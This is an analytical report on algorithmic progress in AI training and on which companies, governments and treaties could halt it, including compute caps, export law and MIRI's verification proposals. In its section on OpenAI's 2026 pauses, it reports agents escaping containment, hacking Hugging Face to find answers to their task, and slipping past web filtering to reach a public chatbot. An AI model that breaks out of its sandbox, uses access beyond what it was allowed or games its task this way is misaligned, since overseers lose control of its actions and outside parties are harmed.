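Byrnes's objection to Epoch AI's figure rests on experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and discovered nothing since, that advantage would still have grown as they bought more chips for larger runs. Epoch AI's method counts such growth as algorithmic progress.

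The researchers trained small models, with between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and removed one improvement at a time. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and their effects overlapped. The individual gains over the LSTM multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured combined gain was 7.9-fold. Multiplying a list of published speedups may therefore overstate their combined effect.

They then trained the LSTM and the transformer at several sizes and extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, all the improvements since 2012 together are worth about 3,360-fold:

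- The transformer accounts for 352-fold.
- The Chinchilla rule accounts for 3.7-fold.
- Everything else accounts for about 2.6-fold.

The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. But in a run of 10^16 operations, the total gain is only about 20-fold. Over 11 years, a developer with a large budget gained about 2.1-fold a year and one with a tiny budget gained about 1.3-fold, even though both could read the same papers.

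These figures depend on extending a trend across about five orders of magnitude, so the 352 could be far off. The experiments also leave out most improvements to data. The general pattern is more reliable, because the advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range the team tested.

A method can therefore reach the whole field and still widen the gap between large and small developers. Small developers may also miss its value. An idea that helps only in large runs looks unimpressive in a small experiment, and might even make a small model worse. Search systems like Karpathy's, which test every change on a small model, would discard it. Only a company that can afford large experiments is likely to find such a method, and it then has the most to gain from keeping it secret.

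When the team removed four minor changes that developers had made to the transformer since 2017, however, efficiency fell by about the same amount at every size. Most of the improvements that AI agents have published so far are also minor, so they may well help small and large developers about equally, provided that they aren't tied to particular hardware.

### Wider access and a longer reach

Even a method that helps every developer equally doesn't let a follower catch up with the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) explains this through two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has.

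Suppose the leader has eight times as much compute as a follower, and efficiency improves eightfold in two years. The follower can now train a model as good as the leader's old one. But the leader can use the same methods in its next run, so it still has eight times as much effective compute as the follower. If the methods work better at scale, the leader pulls further ahead.

Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest developers to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others to follow as costs fall. This lag gives the leaders, and any government they inform, some time to prepare. An open-weight lag of four to eight months leaves little time to prepare for something like automated hacking, and even less if the leader doesn't realise at first what its model can do.

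Whether a constant advantage in compute matters depends on what the models are for. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leader that keeps increasing its spending on compute with a developer on a fixed budget that benefits only from better methods and cheaper hardware. They prove that the gap between the two eventually closes on any score with a ceiling, such as the percentage of right answers. On a score without a ceiling, the gap generally closes only if the score grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is the amount of compute. This function grows so slowly that squaring C adds only 0.7 to it.

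The slope that Mertens and colleagues found shows how the two kinds of score can diverge. Suppose that the leader always has ten times the follower's compute, which adds 0.79 to its log-odds:

| Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap in percentage points | Follower's errors for each error by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68.8% | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 97.7% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 2.2 |

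The gap in scores almost disappears, but the follower's model still makes about twice as many mistakes. For a short task that a person will check anyway, 99% accuracy may be as good as 99.54%. But an agent that has to get 200 steps in a row right would succeed 13% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and 40% of the time at 99.54%. Research is closer to the 200-step task, so a developer whose model looks only slightly worse on a benchmark may be much further behind in using AI to find the next improvement.

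Fogelson and colleagues assume that every improvement in methods reaches both the leading developer and the follower. If the leader keeps some improvements private, the follower's effective compute grows more slowly and the gap between them takes longer to close, even when it is measured by a score with a maximum.

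## Does anyone have the authority to halt improvement across the field?

A developer that keeps its best methods private slows its followers but cannot make them stop. Halting improvement would take one or more of three powers: to stop people and AI systems from looking for new methods (discovery), to stop known methods from reaching other developers (spread), and to stop developers from training with methods they already have (use).

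Having one of these powers doesn't give anyone the others. Preventing the discovery of Muon would have required interrupting a public contest that ran on eight chips, and preventing its spread would have required getting a social media post taken down within hours. Once a method is widely known, only the power over its use still matters, and for Muon that would require controlling what several American and Chinese companies run on their own machines.

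### OpenAI's two pauses

Any company can stop its own research, and OpenAI partly did so twice in 2026. The first pause followed a July incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their task.

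According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then halted every frontier-model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Some research resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs were going ahead.

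This pause was about safety, and OpenAI didn't present it as a halt to finding better methods. It probably didn't stop much of that work, because most of the searches that outsiders know about use small models. The commercial effect was also limited. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the company's new model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI released Astra, with extra safeguards, two days later.

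The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

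The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI can use this system only on its own models and can't stop those of other developers.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Claude Fable 5.1 came out around 1 September, between the two pauses, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Such models take months to develop, so their developers were probably working on them during at least one of the pauses. If methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimated, they improved by about 3% during the 11 days of the second pause. That pause therefore set OpenAI back only slightly, and there is no sign that it slowed the field.

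A longer pause would do a developer more harm. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post in which OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. In September, Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea. All four head leading developers, but none of them can require the other three to slow down. A private agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also break antitrust law.

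### Promises that depend on competitors

The leading American developers have each published a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The three best-known frameworks all make some allowance for competitors.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under this version, Anthropic promises to delay development if it is in the lead and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. The promise is much weaker if Anthropic is behind or level with others.

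The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so this clause may change.

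Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether others do.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, one careful company's restraint protects nobody and leaves the least careful company in front. But the clauses also make restraint fragile. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of holding back for a year, and one defection releases all the others, the chance that they all hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%.

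These frameworks also mostly concern what a model can do, so a developer can adopt a better optimizer without triggering them. OpenAI's 2025 version comes closest to covering algorithmic improvement, with a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement at which the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One way to reach that level is for AI to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is well short of fivefold, though it concerns a different company and a different baseline. The commitment binds only OpenAI, and OpenAI can change it.

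### Chips, clouds and repositories

Nvidia could slow many developers at once by refusing to sell them chips. It couldn't take back the chips it has already sold, and it has announced no way to switch them off. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible back doors, Nvidia said publicly that its chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have any.

Existing chips would last for years. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, faulty processors or their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip (many don't), about half the chips would still be running after seven years. Their owners could keep improving their methods during that time, so even a cluster that never grew would get more done each year.

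A halt to construction would have the same limit. In March, Sanders (2026) proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate, where it went to a committee. The bill would stop companies from building new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards, but existing centres could keep working.

Cloud companies can act more directly, by closing a customer's account and stopping its jobs. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after reviewing how the unit stored intercepted phone calls. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A developer with a huge training run would find it harder to move, since few providers have tens of thousands of spare chips. But Google and xAI own large clusters and don't need another company's permission to use them.

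Code repositories have the least control over what happens once code is published. Git, the system that GitHub and most software projects use, normally gives everyone who copies a project its full history as well as the current version. If GitHub removed a project, anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere.

In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. GitHub removed the code and suspended its developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon posted a copy for research and teaching, and the Treasury then clarified that Americans could publish and discuss the code. The program kept running on thousands of computers around the world. Hugging Face would have the same difficulty with open weights, because it can delete its own copy of a model but not the copies people have already downloaded.

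### What American export controls cover

The Commerce Department enforces the main American law on the spread of technology, the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Emailing an unpublished optimizer from San Francisco to a friend in Shenzhen is therefore an export. Explaining source code or controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same San Francisco office can also count as an export to China (a "deemed export"), unless the colleague has US permanent residence or protected status.

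Whether the engineer needs a licence depends on what the information is and who gets it. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, and ordinary methods for training language models generally aren't on it. People can send unlisted technology to most places without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or to organizations on a blacklist called the Entity List. The department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, so an American would need a licence to send it an unpublished training method.

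Under section 734.7, the regulations stop covering unclassified technology and software once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting them on an open website is enough. Section 734.8 separately exempts fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on sharing it. Zhipu could therefore read about Muon, download the code and build GLM-5 with it without an American licence.

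The controls apply to a method only while it is secret. A company that wants a method to spread can release it from control by posting it online, unless the material is classified or subject to some other rule.

The government could extend the list. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires it to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that matter to national security. In January 2020 the Commerce Department put controls on certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images. In January 2025 it issued a broader rule covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

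A similar rule for unpublished training methods would be very burdensome. The think tank MacroPolo found in 2022 that 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, about the same share as had earned it in the United States. Many have since settled permanently, but companies would still have to find out which conversations between researchers required a licence.

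In October 2022 the US government required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, and some left their jobs there within days. A similar rule for AI could stop Americans from taking methods to a foreign developer, but the developer could still read their published papers.

### Can the government stop someone from publishing code?

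The best precedent for trying to control a mathematical method comes from the 1990s, when the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, so the First Amendment protects it. The majority also found that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and offered no proper review by a court.

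The 1999 opinion is not binding precedent, though people often cite the case as having settled that code is speech. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow and wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." The same court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the panel could do so, the government relaxed its rules, and a judge eventually dismissed what was left of the lawsuit.

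In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the appeals court that covers Ohio also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that code makes a computer do something, and that national security interests can sometimes outweigh the interest in publishing it. Under this approach, the government might defend a narrow rule against publishing a particular dangerous method, but it would have to show that the rule would reduce a real harm. A general ban on publishing better optimizers would be much harder to defend, especially if foreign researchers were publishing them too.

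Encryption spread anyway. During the litigation, volunteers legally carried books containing the source code of the program PGP out of the United States, and people in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the software.

### Secrecy orders and restricted data

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is one of two older laws that let the government impose secrecy on people who don't work for it. It applies to patent applications, which defence agencies can review. If they conclude that publishing an application would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can claim compensation, but can be imprisoned for up to two years for breaking the order. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022.

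In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering an encryption device he had designed. The government withdrew it within weeks, after his university protested. An AI company could receive such an order if it tried to patent a training method. But a company that keeps its method as a trade secret doesn't file an application, and a company that posts the method online before filing has already disclosed it. The order restricts disclosure, so it wouldn't by itself stop a company from using the method privately.

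The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes much further, creating a category called "restricted data" that includes all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons and on producing the material for them. Information falls into this category automatically, even if a physicist with no government job works it out at home, so lawyers call it "born secret". Courts can order people not to disclose restricted data.

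The government tested this power in 1979, when it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had used public sources and interviews. Six months later, after other publications had printed similar information, the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

The Act doesn't cover improvements in AI training, because they aren't data about nuclear weapons. Congress could write a similar law for AI, but it would have a much harder job. The US government created its nuclear weapons programme in secret and owned most of the knowledge from the start, whereas AI methods began in public and thousands of people in dozens of countries already work on them.

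None of these laws gives the government general authority to stop privately funded research. The government paused its funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous from October 2014 to December 2017. Google and OpenAI don't depend on federal research grants, so a similar pause wouldn't stop their research.

The current administration also doesn't want a halt. President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon). In October he named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The force is supposed to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. The industry may get to set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI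 task force*).

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching American proposal, a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

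Separately, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, also lists a "corporate death penalty".

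A third provision matters most for algorithmic improvement. The bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, and it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first trait, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The ban would cover systems a company uses only internally.

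Taken together, the reported provisions would treat different kinds of research very differently:

- A person who designs an optimizer by hand and tests it on a small model would probably be free to continue. A speedrun entry uses millions of times less computation than the 10^25 limit.
- A company that trains a new frontier model above the limit would have to stop until the department was ready, whatever methods it used.
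- A company that runs an agent to search for better training methods might be breaking the law even if the agent's own model were small, because the ban on precursor traits doesn't depend on the limit.
- A researcher who publishes a new method would probably be safe, since these provisions are aimed at AI systems and not at papers.

The scope of the third case depends on what "automate" means. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw the leading models already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". That is a fair reading, but a court could also decide that a system must automate the whole process. In Anthropic's own assessment, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development work, and people were involved in every category of work. The word "greatly" is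 just as vague. Doubling the speed might count, but a 1% saving in training time presumably wouldn't.

The 10^25 limit is clearer but would weaken over time. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched GPT-5, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, so an American company could have trained that model during the pause. If small-scale research kept making training 2.8 times more efficient each year, after three years a run just below the limit would produce a model that would take 2.2 × 10^26 operations to train today (2.8^3 × 10^25). The ban on precursor traits would apply to some of these models, but only after someone had found out what they could do.

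The bill isn't law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Reason points out that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A narrower bill would have to specify whether it forbids AI that rewrites itself, a company's use of AI in its research, or both.

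Even if Congress passed the whole bill, it would not directly bind a laboratory in Beijing. The sponsors acknowledge this. According to their summary, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

### What the European Union can stop

The EU's AI Act regulates what companies put on the European market and deliberately exempts most research. Article 2 excludes AI systems and models developed and used only for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development on any other model before it goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

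The exemption may extend to a company's private research assistant, but no court has decided this. Recital 97 of the Act, which explains how to read the rules, excludes a developer's own model if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and that don't affect people's rights. A company would probably argue that an agent looking for better optimizers fits this description, but a regulator could reply that the optimizer goes into the next product.

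The European Commission has power over finished general-purpose models. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must assess and reduce the dangers, including those that arise from developing it. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

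This applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU as well as to European ones. But a recall would remove only one model from one market. The company could still use the model and its training methods elsewhere, and if it had released the weights, Europeans who had downloaded them would still have their copies. When Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the R1 model and run it.

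### What China can stop

China's rules on AI services have a similar gap. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public.

A different set of rules does cover research. Since December 2023, Chinese organizations that do ethically sensitive AI research have had to set up ethics committees that can suspend or end a project. The rules also require outside experts to conduct a second review of a few kinds of work, including some highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. They don't target algorithmic improvements such as a better optimizer, but they give Chinese authorities a legal basis for intervening in a laboratory, which the American government lacks.

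China also has broad powers to keep technology in the country. In 2020 the government added personalized recommendation algorithms and several kinds of language technology to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. Under the Export Control Law, it can also put temporary controls on unlisted technology for up to two years. So far it has let Chinese developers publish detailed recipes and open weights. It could make them stop, but it couldn't recall anything already published.

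China's government has even more power over people. The Exit and Entry Administration Law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they might endanger national security or interests. In 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports, and The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States.

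In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents that had started in China and moved to Singapore. The Chinese government opened a review of the deal. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that the government had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China, and in April the government ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Beijing evidently still had power over the company after it moved abroad.

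### From legal power to a real halt

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining gives some idea of how far even a strong state can enforce a ban on computing. In the spring of 2021, China had the largest share of the world's Bitcoin mining, which runs on warehouses full of specialized chips. The government ordered miners to stop. University of Cambridge estimates put China's share at about zero in July and August but at 22% in September, apparently because some miners were operating in secret. Others had moved their machines abroad. By the end of the year, worldwide mining had recovered and the United States had become the largest miner.

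A frontier training run is harder to hide or split up than mining because it needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. The government also knows who its leading AI developers are, and it could probably halt large training runs at Moonshot and Alibaba within days. But small experiments that search for better methods are more like the hidden miners, and their results are much easier to move than a warehouse of machines.

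The American record on chip exports is similar. The US government can forbid the sale of advanced chips to China, including many made abroad with American technology. Yet the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, and an unpublished method is even easier to smuggle than a chip.

No institution has authority over the whole field. The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them. A worldwide halt would need a new agreement, such as the one that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes. Until then, the powers are divided roughly like this:

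| Actor | Stop discovery | Stop spread | Stop use | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer | Yes, in its own laboratories | Only of methods still secret | Yes, in its own training runs | One company |
| Chip makers | Slowly, by refusing new sales | No | Slowly; sold chips keep working | Global for new chips |
| Cloud companies | For customers who rent | No | For customers who rent | Their own data centres |
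| Code and model hosts | No | They can remove their own copy | No | Their own sites |
| US government under current law | Only research it funds | Unpublished methods, in some cases | No general power | Domestic, plus many chips abroad |
| US government under the Ban Act | Partly, by banning AI that does research | Not directly | Yes, above 10^25 operations during the pause | Domestic |
| European Commission | Almost none | Not published methods | It can withdraw a model from sale | The EU market |
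| Chinese government | Yes, in practice, at known laboratories | Future publications, exports and travel | Yes, in practice, at known companies | Domestic, plus some pressure abroad |

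## What would a field-wide halt require?

In an international agreement to halt AI progress, the easiest rule to enforce would be a cap on the number of operations anyone may use to train a model, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal, would have a single international consortium do the most advanced work and require everyone else to stay below such a cap. The paper warned that more efficient methods might eventually make the cap useless.

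### Why a fixed cap loosens

Suppose the cap is C operations per training run and methods become g times as efficient each year. After t years, a run at the cap has effective compute of C × g^t. If g is 3, effective compute reaches 9C after two years, so governments would have to lower the cap to C/9 just to keep capability where it was.

How long a cap would last depends heavily on g:

| Yearly gain | Effective compute at the cap after two years | Time until a run at 1% of the cap matches today's run at the full cap |
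|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.7C | 17.6 years |
| 3-fold | 9C | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold | 256C | 1.7 years |

The 16-fold rate would probably fall during a halt, because developers would have no new, stronger models to distil.

A limit on chips loosens in the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would let anyone own up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. MIRI calculates that these chips would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally good model in 81 days. To restore the two-year training time, governments would have to lower the limit to fewer than two chips, and six months later to one. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers. MIRI isn't sure this is possible, and thinks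 it would be wrong even if it were.

### Would a cap also slow discovery?

Researchers need compute for their experiments, so a cap might reduce g as well. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, estimated the compute used in the original experiments behind 36 pretraining methods found in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek's V3 and their predecessors. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the methods, as would a limit on total operations set at what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A quarter of the methods needed almost no training runs, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could now perform in about a day.

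As a rough guide, suppose that losing half the methods halves progress on a logarithmic scale. The yearly gain would fall from a factor of 3 to a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and effective compute at the cap would take four years instead of two to grow ninefold.

The slowdown could be larger than that. Barnett counted only published experiments, and failed attempts may have used far more compute. Many methods also need confirmation in large runs, as Muon did. The compute behind a typical new method has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so the same cap would block more research now than in the past. Part of the threefold gain also came from ever larger training runs, which a cap would prevent.

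But researchers with less compute would also waste less of it, and would look for methods that suit small runs. People invented Muon for a contest that uses eight H100s, half of what the draft would allow without monitoring. ByteDance's agent found its rounding trick on a consumer graphics card. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that even the strictest hardware controls wouldn't stop language models from improving. A cap would therefore delay progress, but a lasting halt would have to stop the research too.

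### What countries would have to agree to

MIRI's draft combines a cap with a ban on research. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, where each could veto any decision. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Other countries would therefore have to join too, and the coalition would give them a strong reason to by refusing to sell AI chips to non-members. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has a disputed status, so it would accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

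The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s together | Only at declared, monitored sites |
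| Running existing models | Allowed if inspectors can verify what the chips are doing |

DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train V3 in 2024, so the ban starts well below the frontier. People could keep using today's models, but nobody could train new ones of that size. MIRI set the limit low partly to leave room for improvements in methods made before the agreement starts or despite it.

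The research ban covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

The ban applies only to methods that would "significantly" increase capability or "dramatically" cut the compute needed. It would clearly cover an optimizer that halves training costs, but probably not AlphaEvolve's 1% saving. Yet seventy separate 1% gains would double efficiency (1.01^70 ≈ 2), and AI agents are best at finding small gains. The coalition's technical staff could tighten the definition, but a stricter one would also cover much ordinary programming.

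### Published methods and released weights

Because the draft can't make people forget published methods, it would have the coalition keep a list of approved methods. Any run of more than 10^22 operations could use only methods on the list. If inspectors found an unlisted optimizer in the code for such a run, they would have evidence that somebody had done banned research. Nobody would check the code for smaller runs.

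MIRI also accepts that people will keep using open weights they have already downloaded. The limit of 10^23 operations on further training is meant to stop them from making those models much stronger. But many useful changes take far less compute. Training a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 operations (six per weight per token), so the owner wouldn't even have to report it.

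*The Closing Window* explains why a halt is easier to enforce before developers train a dangerous model than after. Training might take 10,000 chips or more, but a few chips are enough to run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government.

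If a model can find better training methods by itself, a halt has to control how people run it, which is much harder than controlling training. MIRI judged in its 2025 draft that existing models didn't obviously have this ability, but that judgement now looks out of date given METR's findings about Anthropic. A halt that began today would have to monitor what people do with existing models, or accept that agents will keep looking for improvements.

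### Checking the chips

Inspectors could start on some of this work immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another MIRI study, finds that most verification methods still need years of development, but that physical access can often replace them.

| What inspectors need to know | What they could use soon | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visits, cameras, sales records | Chips that securely report their own location |
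| Whether chips are training a model or only running one | Slow connections between groups of chips | A tamper-proof processor attached to each chip |
| Whether a company has described its computations truthfully | Temporary access to its code | A data centre that both sides trust to repeat part of the work |
| Whether a company has deleted a model | Nothing reliable | No known solution |

The slow connections work because chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge tables of numbers, while a model answering a question only has to send text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a slow one to the outside could still serve customers, but it would be of little use in a larger training run. This needs only minor changes to existing technology. The tamper-proof processor is more ambitious, though MIRI thought developers could design and test one version in less than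 two years and then add it to existing chips.

New chips are fairly easy to track, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Chips already sold are harder to find. MIRI expects that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but isn't sure about one with 1,000. At the speed MIRI assumes, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, 30 times the draft's limit. It could repeat the training of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in about ten weeks. A halt would therefore require inspectors to find clusters this small, which they may not be able to do.

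### Why research is harder to check

A researcher may need only a few chips to find a better method, and the result may be a page of code. Inspectors at the large data centres would not see such work. Someone with the 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored could repeat the record NanoGPT speedrun about 700,000 times a year.

To enforce a field-wide halt, governments would have to monitor the people who do the research. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview these people regularly and check where they work. Governments could also pay them to do other work. In 1994 the United States, Russia and others set up a centre that funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills.

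That might work for 5,000 people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics. An interviewer also has to judge what somebody intended. A hospital researcher who improves an optimizer for reading X-rays may have improved it for chatbots too. Governments would also have to prove that they had no secret programme, which could mean letting a rival into military laboratories.

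Tracking people is also much less useful if AI agents can do the research. A state could keep a capable model on a small private cluster and give only a few trusted staff access.

People doing secret research would probably need a large training run at some point to turn their methods into a much stronger model, and inspectors have a better chance of noticing that run than the research itself. However, the run could be smaller if their methods were better.

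### Violations, withdrawal and the end of a halt

The coalition would learn about violations mainly from national intelligence services and from whistleblowers, who would be offered protection and asylum by member countries. It could also demand to inspect a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously to each inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. If one of them did, the other could only rely on its own intelligence services and threaten to leave the coalition.

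Punishments would start with sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorizes members to sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of anyone trying to build superintelligence, and other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. MIRI thinks the agreement needs this threat to deter cheating. The threat might deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States accepting an air strike on its own data centres because a treaty allowed it.

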